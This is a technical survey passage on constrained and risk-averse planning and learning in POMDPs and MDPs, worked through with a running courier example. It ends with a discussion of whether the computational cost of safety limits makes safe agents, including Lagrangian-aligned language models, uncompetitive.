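With a constant horizon, the number of possible histories is polynomial, so the planner can treat each history as a state. Ordinary search then solves the unconstrained problem, and the occupancy-measure linear program solves the constrained problem when policies may be randomized. The constrained problem is hard if the policy must be deterministic, just as it is when the agent observes the state.

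### Infinitely many beliefs

For longer runs, the linear program needs a variable for every action at every belief the agent can reach. If the courier keeps making fast trips on the same road, the probability it assigns to ice after n safe trips is 0.4 × 0.75ⁿ/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75ⁿ), which is different for every n. The program is still exact if only finitely many beliefs are reachable, but that number can be very large. With two actions and two observations, there can be 4⁹ = 262,144 histories before the tenth step.

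As in a fully observed constrained MDP, the optimal policy may have to randomize. Isom and colleagues assumed that deterministic policies were enough, based on theorems about models in which no single state has positive probability. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2011) point out in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* that beliefs don't satisfy this condition, because an action leads to at most one new belief per observation, so each belief it can lead to has positive probability.

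In their counterexample, an agent can cash in once, at a cost of 1, and earns 1 if it is still in the good state. At each step, it has a 0.1 probability of leaving that state without noticing. With γ = 0.9 and a budget of 0.95 on expected discounted cost, a deterministic agent can't cash in immediately, so it has to wait a step, and its expected discounted reward is 0.81. An agent that cashes in immediately with probability 0.95, and otherwise never does, gets 0.95.

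### Planning for all beliefs in advance

Isom and colleagues extended the standard exact method for POMDPs to constrained POMDPs. A plan that specifies an action after each observation has a fixed expected reward from each hidden state, so the planner can store these rewards as a vector. The plan's value at a belief is the average of the vector's entries, weighted by the probability of each state. The extension gives each plan a second vector for its cost.

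Each step of the backward pass combines an action with one old plan for each observation. With two actions and three observations, the number of plans would grow from 1 to 2, 16, 8,192, and about a trillion in four steps. The method therefore keeps only plans that, for at least one belief, are the best of those that satisfy the constraint. It checks each plan by solving a mixed-integer program. Isom and colleagues considered the method suitable only for modestly sized problems.

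Their example is an alarm that should detect a change quickly, with a false-alarm probability of at most 0.2. After four backward steps, the method recommends raising the alarm once the probability of a change exceeds 0.40. They compare this favourably with a known conservative threshold of 0.80. But if the rule runs until it raises an alarm, it breaks the 0.2 limit. In this model, one observation multiplies the odds of a change by at most 4, so the probability is at most 0.73 when the alarm sounds, and more than a quarter of alarms are false. The method looked only four steps ahead, which may explain the error.

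Kim and colleagues identify another problem. Discarding every plan that costs more than the budget at a belief forces the policy to meet the full budget again at every later step, which the original constraint doesn't require. Their method instead records the admissible cost d, the expected cost that the agent may still incur, and updates it by

$$d_{t+1}=\frac{d_t-c(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma}.$$

The planner works on a sample of pairs (b, d), where b is a belief and d is the admissible cost. At each pair, a small linear program finds the mixture of stored plans with the highest reward and an expected cost of at most d. With one budget, the mixture needs at most two plans. When the agent acts, it draws a plan from the mixture and resets d to that plan's expected cost. The admissible cost plays the same role as the target in value-set iteration.

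This method handled a problem with thousands of states, but it isn't guaranteed to find the optimal plan. It gives the agent the same d after every observation, which avoids trying every division of the allowance. Suppose the icy-road courier has an allowance of 0.15 and goes fast first. It then has 0.05 left whether or not it has an accident, so it goes fast again with probability 0.6 after a safe trip and 0.2 after an accident. This earns 18.24, less than the optimal 18.51, because the optimal plan uses none of the allowance after an accident.

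Another approach makes the linear program finite by choosing a grid of beliefs and replacing every other belief with a weighted average of grid points. This tends to make the computed value too high, because it treats the agent as if it knew which grid point applies. If the courier's grid contains only "certainly icy" and "certainly dry", the computed value is 19.2, the value for a courier that can see the ice. The planner should therefore compute the true reward and cost of the resulting policy.

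It is easy to check whether a policy satisfies the constraints if the policy is a finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states and a rule for moving between them after each observation. Its expected reward and expected cost can each be found by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per pair of hidden state and memory state. *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for computing such a controller with performance guarantees. The method outperformed a constrained version of point-based value iteration on a suite of benchmarks.

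Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and Cevik (2022), in *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained POMDPs*, tested grid-based linear programs on five problems. For infinite horizons, requiring a deterministic policy tended to lower the reward but hardly affected the running time. For finite horizons, it tended to increase the running time but hardly affected the reward.

### Searching while the agent acts

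An online planner computes only the next action, then plans again from the new belief. Lee and colleagues introduced a method of this kind for constrained POMDPs in 2018. It combines tree search with a Lagrange multiplier λ:

1. Draw a hidden state from the current belief and simulate a run from it. At each point, prefer actions with a high estimated reward minus λ times the estimated cost, with a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.
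2. Update the estimates. Raise λ if the estimated cost of the preferred action exceeds the remaining budget, and lower it otherwise.
3. After many simulations, take the best action, observe the result, and update both the belief and the remaining budget.

For the icy-road courier, the right penalty is about 43.4 per accident. A second fast trip earns 4 extra and carries an expected penalty of 3.6 after a safe first trip and 10.9 after an accident, so the courier correctly takes it only after a safe first trip. Only the first trip is a tie, so the planner still has to find the probability 6/7 for it.

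Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, note that the 2018 method is proved to converge only asymptotically and under additional assumptions. After a limited number of simulations, it guarantees neither optimality nor feasibility. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) extends the method to continuous spaces. The 2018 method adjusts λ only at the root of the tree. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) instead gives each history in the tree its own multiplier. It could also handle constraints that apply again after every history, as subprocess limits do.

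A planner can also use a multiplier offline by repeatedly passing the penalized problem to an ordinary POMDP solver. *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves guarantees for this approach, both with an exact solver and with one whose error is bounded. The method is therefore only as reliable as the solver, which faces all the difficulty of unconstrained POMDPs.

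ConstrainedZero, a 2024 online planner cited in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026), handles chance constraints with learned estimates of the failure probability. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) replaces the usual average of each step's cost over the belief with the CVaR of that cost. If the courier averages over the worst 40% of its belief, it treats the first trip as if the road were certainly icy. After one safe fast trip, the worst 40% includes some probability that the road is dry, and the accident probability it uses drops from 0.25 to 0.21.

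### Remembering only the recent past

Zaccaria and colleagues replace the belief with a window of the last l + 1 observations and l actions. There are finitely many windows, so they form the states of an ordinary constrained MDP. Their analysis assumes filter stability, which means that two different beliefs move closer together by at least a factor of 1 − κ whenever the agent adds the same action and observation to both. If costs and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the window changes any policy's expected total by at most

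$$\delta(l)=\frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the planner lowers the budget by δ(l), every policy that meets the lower budget in the window model also meets the true budget. The reward then approaches the optimum as the window grows, as long as some policy stays under the true budget by more than 2δ(l).

With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, a window with l = 3 gives a bound of 25, which is useless because no total can exceed 10. A bound of 0.1 requires l = 11. At that length, there are about 10¹⁵ possible windows with four actions and five observations.

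Zaccaria and colleagues tested a primal-dual algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid where the agent sees only signals such as "edge" or "near hazard". The average reward loss and average constraint violation both approached zero, and longer windows brought them closer to zero. As with most methods of this type, the guarantee covers only the average of all the policies the algorithm produces.

Filter stability can fail in simple models. In the courier example, an icy road stays icy all day and slow trips reveal nothing about it, so they never bring two different beliefs closer together. A courier with a short window would forget an accident after a few slow trips and might go fast again on a road it knew was icy. If an observation can reveal a permanent fact, such as a broken sensor, the policy should record that fact outside the window.

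### An approximation scheme for short horizons

The approximation scheme of Khonji and colleagues finds deterministic policies and assumes the horizon h is constant. A plan is a selection of actions from the tree of all action-observation sequences. It may include an action only if it also includes the actions that lead to it, and it may include at most one action after each observation.

Planning is a knapsack problem on a tree, because each action's contribution to the expected reward and cost doesn't depend on the rest of the plan and can be computed in advance. For example, a fast second trip after a safe fast first trip adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the courier's expected pay and 0.9 × 0.083 = 0.075 to the expected number of accidents.

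Like McMahan's 2024 scheme, this one rounds only the rewards, so the policy meets the budget. Its reward is at least 1 − ε times that of the best deterministic policy. If n is the number of actions in the tree, the running time is of order n³/ε, where

$$n=\sum_{t=1}^{h}|A|^t\,|O|^{t-1},$$

and |A| and |O| are the numbers of actions and observations. With four actions, five observations and ε = 0.1, a billion operations per second would take about 48 seconds for three steps, four days for four steps and 97 years for five.

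The scheme needs a constant horizon because n grows exponentially with h. Without one, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP, even for a POMDP with no constraint. Khonji and colleagues argue that short horizons are realistic, since a self-driving car may plan less than 10 seconds ahead. But at one decision per second, a 10-second horizon is far more than the scheme can handle. *Approximability and efficient algorithms for constrained fixed-horizon POMDPs with durative actions* (Khonji, 2023) extends the model to actions of different lengths, so that one decision can cover several seconds.

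The same scheme handles chance constraints if a run ends as soon as it reaches a failure state. The planner counts each step's failure probability only over runs that have not yet failed. For a courier whose day ends with the first accident, the probability of an accident over two fast trips is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.083 = 0.175.

The scheme may return a plan that stops before the horizon. This is safe for an underwater glider that can always float to the surface, but not for a car on a motorway. Khonji and colleagues say they can extend the scheme to require plans that cover the full horizon. Santana and colleagues published a heuristic forward search for chance-constrained POMDPs in 2016. According to Khonji and colleagues, that method can report that no policy exists even when one covers the full horizon, so such a report doesn't prove that the limit can't be met.

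### Policies with a small memory

For long runs, a planner can instead limit the policy's memory. In *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) study whether an agent can meet a chance constraint on failing to reach a target.

| Required probability of reaching the target | Any policy | Policy with constant memory |
|---|---|---|
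| Exactly 1 | EXP-complete | NP-complete |
| As close to 1 as desired | Undecidable | NP-complete |
| At least a given number, such as 0.95 | Undecidable | ETR-complete |

ETR stands for the existential theory of the reals. Its typical problem is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class contains NP, but it is not known whether it is larger. So a chance constraint with a fixed threshold can be hard even for a policy with no memory.

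The first two rows differ because an agent may be able to bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1 without ever reaching 1. In an example by Asadi and colleagues, an agent that observes nothing can wait or commit. Waiting moves it to a good state with some probability, say 0.5 per step, and committing succeeds only from there. An agent that waits ten times and then commits succeeds with probability 0.999, but it has to count to ten. An agent without memory can commit with probability 0.01 at every step, which succeeds with probability 0.98 and takes about 100 steps on average.

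The new result is the middle entry in the last column. To show that the problem is in NP, Asadi and colleagues prove that if small-memory policies can come arbitrarily close to certainty, some of them have a simple form. In these policies, each action has a rank k, and the agent takes it with probability proportional to εᵏ for a small ε. In the example, waiting has rank 0 and committing has rank 1. The ranks have a short description that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

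The hardness proof uses 3-SAT, much like the proof for stationary policies under subprocess limits. A memoryless policy must again give each variable the same value in every clause, here because the agent sees which variable is involved but not which clause it is in or whether it is negated. The problem stays NP-complete for any amount of memory polynomial in the size of the model, and for tasks such as returning to a base repeatedly.

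## Learning a constrained or risk-averse policy from data

All the planning methods so far assume known transition probabilities. In most applications, the planner must estimate these from data. With even a small error, a policy that meets the limit under the estimates can break it under the true probabilities. The difficulty of the problem then depends on the number of observations needed as well as the computing time.

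Suppose the courier's planner has to estimate the accident probability of a fast trip, which is 0.1. About 3,500 test trips give an estimate within 0.01 of the true value, with 95% confidence. If the estimate is 0.1, the true value could be 0.11, and the plan with 1.5 fast trips on average would then have 0.165 expected accidents, over the budget of 0.15. A planner that must stay within the budget therefore has to assume 0.11. It can allow only 1.36 fast trips on average, and the courier earns 17.45 instead of 18. Reducing that loss from 0.55 to 0.1 takes about 120,000 test trips.

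### Small violations or none

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, bound the number of samples needed for discounted problems with one budget. Their planner can query a simulator, which returns a random next state for any state and action. The planner must find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best achievable under the budget. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy may exceed the budget by up to ε, and under strict feasibility it may not exceed it. The bound for strict feasibility also depends on the slack ζ, the gap between the budget and the expected cost of the safest policy.

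The table omits constant and logarithmic factors. Its numbers are for 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible total.

| Requirement | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10¹⁰ |
| Budget, relaxed | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10¹⁰ |
| Budget, strict | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | 10¹² for ζ = 10, 10¹⁴ for ζ = 1 |

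A budget therefore adds almost nothing to the amount of data needed if small violations are acceptable. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the strict bound by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

Their algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often, builds an estimated model, and solves it with a slightly changed budget. In the relaxed case, it loosens the budget so that the true optimal policy stays admissible despite the estimation errors. The solution then earns about as much reward as that policy, and the errors lead to a small budget overrun, which this case allows.

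In the strict case, the algorithm has to tighten the budget, which lowers the reward at a rate given by the Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier can be as high as about 1/((1 − γ)ζ), so to lose at most ε, the algorithm can tighten the budget by only about ε(1 − γ)ζ. It must then estimate expected costs to within that amount. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, which gives the extra factor 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

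The same error in estimated cost loses more reward when the slack ζ is smaller. In an example with two options, the risky one earns 100 and exceeds the cost budget by ζ, while the safe one earns 0 and stays ζ below the budget. The best policy that meets the budget on average chooses each option half the time and earns 50. If ζ = 10 and the planner overestimates the safe option's cost by 1, it chooses the safe option too often and earns 2.6 less. If ζ = 1, an error of only 0.1 causes the same loss.

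The numbers in the table are useful for comparing requirements but not for planning an experiment, because the constants and logarithms in the proof multiply the count by several hundred thousand in the relaxed example. The planner doesn't have to know the slack in advance, since it can estimate the slack to within a factor of two with a limited number of extra samples. With several budgets, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) takes each policy's smallest margin over all budgets and defines the slack as the largest of these.

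### Learning while acting, and long-run averages

An agent without a simulator can only try actions in the states it reaches. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that about SAH³/ε² runs of H steps are enough in the relaxed case and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict case. It assumes that the agent already knows one safe policy and its true expected cost.

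The guarantee of zero violation applies to the policy returned at the end. Liu and colleagues also limit violations during learning, but they add up the overruns of all runs, positive and negative, before checking whether the total is positive, so cautious runs can offset dangerous ones. Suppose the courier always drives fast on three days out of four and always slowly on the fourth. Its total violation is zero, although it exceeds the budget by 0.05 expected accidents on each fast day. Liu and colleagues mention a stricter measure from earlier work that counts only the positive overruns. By that measure, the violation would reach 37.5 over 1,000 days.

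For long-run averages, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) gives bounds of SA·L/ε² for the relaxed case and SA·L/(ε²ζ²) for the strict case. L replaces the horizon and is the sum of two bounds that hold for every deterministic policy. The first limits the expected time before the agent settles into the states it will keep revisiting, and the second limits how much the starting state can change the accumulated reward or cost. The upper bounds assume a condition on how much future totals vary from step to step. The matching lower bound for general models covers only methods that sample every state and action equally often.

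In all three settings, requiring strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples by the inverse square of the slack, measured as a share of the largest possible cost. A slack of 10% requires 100 times as many samples, and 1% requires 10,000 times as many. Relaxing a budget that even the safest policy barely meets can therefore save more data than using a better algorithm.

Wei and colleagues compute a policy that randomly picks one deterministic policy at the start and follows it forever. A single agent may therefore exceed the limit permanently, like the robots that randomly pick their plan once, at installation.

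### Learning from the worst runs

The CVaR at level α depends mostly on the worst fraction α of the runs, which is only 100 of 10,000 runs when α = 0.01. Its formula divides the expected shortfall by α, which also divides the error by α. For totals between 0 and 1, the error of the average shortfall over n runs is at most about √(α/n), because only about a fraction α of the runs fall below the threshold. The error of the CVaR is therefore at most about 1/√(αn), so for α = 0.01 the same precision takes up to about 100 times as many runs as for the mean. An analysis that ignores how rarely shortfalls occur gives an error of 1/(α√n), which would require 10,000 times as many runs.

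Research on learning with CVaR has gradually closed this gap. Researchers usually measure performance by regret, the sum over K runs of the difference between the best CVaR and the CVaR of the policy used in each run. If regret grows like √K, the average difference per run falls like 1/√K.

Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved the first regret bounds for CVaR in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Before each run, their algorithm estimates the model from the data so far. It then moves some probability from each uncertain transition to an imaginary state with the highest possible reward, and plans in this optimistic model. The agent therefore tries actions it knows little about until it has enough data on them. After K runs, the regret is at most of order H^1.5 S^1.5 √(AK)/α. With H = 10 steps, S = 100 states, A = 10 actions and α = 0.1, the exact bound guarantees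 an average loss below a tenth of the largest possible total reward only after about 4 × 10¹⁵ runs.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) reduced the regret to the order of √(SAK)/α, and to the optimal √(SAK/α) if the total reward has a continuous distribution. This condition excludes models such as the courier's, which has only a few possible totals. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) removes the condition for models with known rewards and unknown transitions. The remaining terms of its bound still grow with 1/α. They matter less as K grows but may dominate when the tail is very small relative to the number of runs. For models with a compact hidden structure, *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) gives a sample bound that doesn't grow with the number of states but contains a factor of 1/α².

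These results do not extend to value-at-risk. The bound by Bastani and colleagues requires that a small change in the probabilities cause only a small change in the objective, but value-at-risk is a quantile, which can change a lot when the probabilities change slightly. These results also don't make learning safe. Regret compares the CVaR of the agent's policies with that of the best policy, and an optimistic agent deliberately tries uncertain actions, which may be dangerous.

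### A multiplier that keeps moving

For large models, the common procedure repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of runs and record their rewards and costs.
2. Change the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that, according to the data, increases the reward minus λ times the cost. This is a policy-gradient step.
3. Add η times the difference between the average cost and the budget to λ, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

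The policy can oscillate, as described for the Lagrangian form of planning, and the averages can hide this.

Suppose the courier's policy adapts fully in each round, λ starts at 0.5 and η is 20. The courier drives fast while λ is below 40, and each fast round raises λ by 1. After 40 rounds, λ is 40.5 and the courier switches to slow trips, which lower λ by 3 in one round. From then on, three fast rounds follow each slow one. Over 1,000 rounds, the average is 0.152 expected accidents, close to the budget of 0.15, but neither policy is good on its own, because the fast one has 0.2 expected accidents and the slow one earns only 12.

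If λ never reaches zero, the average overrun equals the total change in λ divided by the product of η and the number of rounds, which here is 40/(20 × 1,000) = 0.002. So if λ stays bounded, the average overrun approaches zero or falls below it, but the last policy may still exceed the budget.

A smoothed training curve also hides the problem, because a moving average over four rounds is exactly 0.15 once the cycle has started. The multiplier looks almost steady too, moving only between 37.5 and 40.5. The planner should therefore stop learning and run the last policy and several earlier ones separately on fresh data. If some are clearly above the budget and others clearly below, only the mixture is safe.

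Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm returns such a mixture, with equal weight on every policy it computed. In the relaxed example, the proof's limit is about 5 × 10¹¹ rounds, far too many to store a policy from each. Since two policies are enough for one budget, the planner can instead evaluate the distinct policies in the estimated model and keep only the best pair.

### Learning a deterministic policy

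A user who wants one deterministic policy cannot use a mixture. In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) add noise to the actions or parameters of a deterministic policy so that the agent explores, and remove the noise after training. The method handles continuous states and actions and several budgets, and its convergence rate doesn't depend on the number of states or actions.

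To stop the oscillation, they subtract (ω/2)λ² from the Lagrangian. For a given policy, the best multiplier is now its overrun (the amount by which it exceeds the budget) divided by ω, or zero if there is no overrun. This makes the last policy converge but introduces a bias, because a positive multiplier now requires an overrun. For the courier, whose multiplier is 40, the overrun is 40ω, or 0.004 expected accidents when ω = 0.0001. The planner can compensate by lowering the budget by the same amount.

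The proof assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that a policy that no small change can improve is already close to the best. This assumption explains why the result does not contradict the NP-hardness of planning with deterministic policies. The hard cases involve choices such as taking or leaving an item, where a method that changes one item at a time can get stuck at many poor selections. Continuous actions can remove the difficulty. If the courier could drive at any speed between slow and fast, with pay and accident risk rising in proportion, it could drive three quarters of the way from slow to fast on both trips and earn 18 with 0.15 expected accidents, without randomizing. It is hard to check whether a real control problem satisfies the assumption, so the guarantee is more useful for explaining why the method can work than for certifying a particular policy.

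In tests on constrained control tasks, Montenegro and colleagues found that their method compared well with existing ones, particularly when they deployed the deterministic policy. They also describe a rival method, D-PGPD, that learns a deterministic policy directly and relies on the environment's randomness for exploration. It handles only one constraint, and its guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε¹⁸ samples, or 10¹⁸ for ε = 0.1.

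Removing the noise can raise or lower the policy's cost, so the deterministic policy needs to be tested separately. The average accident risk falls if risk rises faster and faster with speed, but it increases if risk rises steeply at first and then levels off.

### Testing the finished policy

A test of a policy doesn't depend on how the planner found it. If the accident rate per run is p, the probability of n independent runs without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. After n accident-free runs, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is therefore about 3/n, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 accident-free runs.

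Even a good policy will often fail this test. A policy with a true accident rate of 0.0005, half the limit, completes 3,000 runs without an accident only 22% of the time. Allowing one accident raises the number of runs needed to about 4,750. The tester has to fix the number of runs and allowed accidents in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the stated confidence false.

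Testing many policies and keeping one that passes has the same effect. If a training run produces 20 policies, all with a rate of exactly 0.001, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The chosen policy needs to be tested again on new runs. If each robot draws its plan once at installation, one robot's runs test only that robot's plan.

Accident-free runs also provide little information about how bad an accident would be. Even 3,000 of them are barely enough to rule out the delivery company that has 150 accidents on one day in a thousand.

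The number of test runs doesn't depend on the size of the model, whereas computing the probability exactly can be PP-hard. The test is easier because it may be wrong 5% of the time and can't distinguish nearly equal rates. Estimating a rate near 0.001 to within 10% takes about 380,000 runs, and halving the error takes four times as many.

For very rare failures, exact computation can be easier than testing. Confirming a limit of one failure in a billion runs by testing would take three billion runs without a failure. For the earlier model with 1,000 states, 100 steps and a budget of 1,000 euros, computing a fixed policy's probability of exceeding the budget takes under two minutes. That result is only as accurate as the model's transition probabilities, and data from a few thousand runs can't confirm the probabilities of the rare transitions that matter most for such a limit.

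## Whether planning hardness makes safe agents uncompetitive

The hardness results can be used to argue that safe agents will lose to unsafe ones. Planning under a safety limit, or with an aversion to risk, is harder than planning for reward alone. Harder planning takes more computing time or gives worse performance, so competition favours whoever leaves the limit out.

The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry defines the term, also called a safety tax, as the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one. Jan Leike, who worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% tax on performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to a rival's model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to build highly capable AI, describes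 the tax as a burden in computation and time that slows development. These arguments cover every kind of safety tax, so the hardness theorems support them only if planning makes up a large part of the total.

### Three costs with different causes

A safety requirement can cost reward, computing time and data. Suppose the courier may have an accident in at most 15% of its runs.

| Situation | Expected pay |
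|---|---|
| No limit | 20 |
| Best randomized plan under the limit | 18.4 |
| Linear program that limits expected accidents to 0.15 instead | 18 |
| The same program, with the accident rate estimated from 3,500 test trips | 17.45 |

The safety requirement itself causes the drop from 20 to 18.4. Even a planner with unlimited computing power would lose this much, because the courier has to drive slowly more often. The next 0.4 is lost by solving an easier problem than the one the user stated, and the last 0.55 by not knowing the accident rate exactly. Planning difficulty therefore accounts for at most 0.4 of the 2.55 lost, or about a sixth. If the user had asked for at most 0.15 expected accidents, the requirement would account for the whole drop from 20 to 18.

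Lost reward lowers the performance of a company's agent, extra computation raises development cost, and collecting test data mostly causes delay. Leike similarly separates taxes on performance, development effort and time to deployment, and AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes between performance, cost and date.

### The case that planning hardness matters little

In the earlier model with 1,000 states, planning for reward alone takes about a second. A limit on expected cost adds one row to the linear program, or about twenty passes of backward induction. A chance constraint on a budget of 1,000 euros takes up to six hours, about 20,000 times as long as planning for reward alone, but the company has to compute the policy only once and can then run it on a whole fleet.

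Whether harder planning makes a safe agent uncompetitive depends on planning's share of the total cost. Leike gives the example of using AI systems for alignment research. If that work costs 1% of a new system's development budget, a 1,000% tax raises it to only about 11%.

Hardness proofs also concern exact answers on the worst inputs, and rounding the costs or allowing random choices often removes the difficulty.

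A company that ignores safety doesn't plan optimally either. Planning for reward alone is already intractable in the worst case when the agent sees only part of the state or when the number of states is huge. Most commercially valuable agents act in such environments, so this company and a competitor building safe agents both rely on heuristics. How well the safe agents compete depends on the performance gap between the two companies' heuristics, which complexity classes don't measure.

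### The case that it matters

Users and regulators often state a limit as a probability. The engineers in the bridge example want evidence, before the bridge opens, that the chance of failure is at most one in a million. Computing such a probability exactly can be PP-hard, and confirming the limit by testing takes about three million runs without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each complete one run a day would need about eight years, while a rival that offers no guarantee can start selling immediately.

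Planning with a substitute that makes the problem easier can lose a lot of reward. Over a hundred trips, using nested CVaR at the 10% level reduces the courier's mean reward by a quarter, because the planner rejects the fast plan even though that plan has the better CVaR of the total. A planner using entropic value-at-risk accepts the fast plan, so the size of the loss depends on the substitute.

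Computation time also multiplies when a user sets several limits. With two budgets of 1,000 instead of one, a backward pass takes about 12 days instead of 17 minutes. McMahan's polynomial scheme for chance constraints is far too slow even for a model with 100 states. An agent that plans while it acts must repeat the computation at every decision, so it can't compute a plan once and share it across a fleet. It also has to finish in time to act, so a car that must choose within a second can't use a method that takes an hour.

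### Measurements on simulated robots

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compare constrained and unconstrained learning on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained proximal policy optimization (PPO), which ignores costs, and seven methods that take costs into account. They ran each method for 500 million steps, with ten random seeds. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25.

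The table gives the highest reward any of the seven methods earned within the limit, as a share of PPO's reward on the same task.

| Task | What causes cost | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Touching or entering hazards | 94% | 218% |
| Point Push | Touching or entering hazards | 100% | 82% |
| Point Circle | Leaving the permitted area, hazards | 90% | 45% |
| Reacher Reach | Moving the arm through hazards | 86% | 61% |
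| Walker Pathway | Stepping into hazards, falling | 111% | 39% |
| Humanoid Velocity | Exceeding a speed limit | 45% | 35% |
| Humanoid Height | Rising above a height limit | 93% | 71% |
| Spider Lift | Putting restricted feet on the ground | 99% | 1% |

The median share is 93% at the easiest level and 53% at the hardest. These figures use the best of seven methods, picked after the results were known, so they overstate what a user who has to choose in advance could expect. PPOLag, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, was the only method to stay within every limit at the two harder levels, but its median share at the hardest level was only 23%. Individual entries are also uncertain, because on some tasks the 95% confidence interval after ten seeds extends about 30% of the mean on either side.

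These losses would look prohibitive by Leike's standard of 10%, but they combine the effect of the safety requirement with failures of training. The hardest version of Humanoid Velocity rewards moving forward but allows only half the speed that an unconstrained robot reaches, so even a perfect planner would lose much of the reward. In the hardest version of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to keep four feet off the ground, and no safe policy learned to walk. Nobody has computed the true optimum for these tasks, so the experiment can't show whether a better safe policy exists.

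Training failures can be large in Point Goal. At the hardest level, PPO earned a reward of 25.7, while a constrained method earned 56.0 within the safety limit. An unconstrained agent could follow the same policy as the constrained one, so PPO earned less than half the best possible unconstrained reward. Solid obstacles block the robot at this level, so a method that learns to avoid them for safety may also reach its goals faster.

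Tuning had a similar effect. In a separate test on the easiest version of Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clip setting, which limits how far one update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. This raised the reward of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, while their costs stayed between 24.9 and 25.9. PPO with the original clip had earned 64.5 at a cost of 228. Someone who saw only the untuned results would have attributed the lost reward to the constraint, when it came from the optimizer.

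The extra computation was modest. The constrained methods that estimate future cost train a second value network the same size as the one for reward, which roughly doubles the network computation but leaves the number of simulated steps unchanged.

PPOLag lost much more reward when the limit was tightened from 25 to 15 than it gained when the limit was loosened to 35. In the exact problem, too, each additional unit of budget adds at most as much reward as the previous one. But the benchmark tests only limits on expected cost, which don't make planning harder when policies may randomize, so it can't measure how much reward is lost under a chance constraint or a limit on every run.

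### Language models with separate reward and cost models

A language model writing a response is an agent in an MDP. Its state is the prompt and the text so far, and its action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Since the state contains the whole past, it doesn't have to be extended to track safety limits that require memory. The number of possible texts is so large that nobody plans exactly, with or without a safety limit.

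Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. *Safe RLHF* (2023) adds a cost model that learns from judgments about harm. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating one Lagrange multiplier that enforces a limit on expected cost.

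Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how little this limit adds to the mathematical problem. For a prompt x and a response y, let r(x, y) be the reward, c(x, y) the cost and τ the budget. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the relative entropy between the new policy and a reference model π_ref, so the new policy can't move too far from the reference. For any multiplier λ, the best policy is

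$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The expected cost never rises as the multiplier λ grows, so a binary search finds the λ that meets the budget. This works if some policy stays strictly below the budget.

Suppose a reference model gives a harmful answer with reward 2 and cost 1, or a harmless one with reward 1 and cost 0, with equal probability. With β = 1 and no cost limit, the best policy gives the harmful answer 73% of the time. If the expected cost may be at most 0.25, the multiplier λ is about 2.1 and the probability falls to 25%. Because of the relative entropy term, each value of λ has only one best policy, whereas the courier's policies tied at the right penalty.

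Chittepu and colleagues estimated λ from a small set of prompts and left the language model unchanged. Their program uses best-of-N sampling, which draws several responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest r − λc. They tested it on two models with about 3 billion parameters. For the Llama model, the estimated λ was 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the cost limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary.

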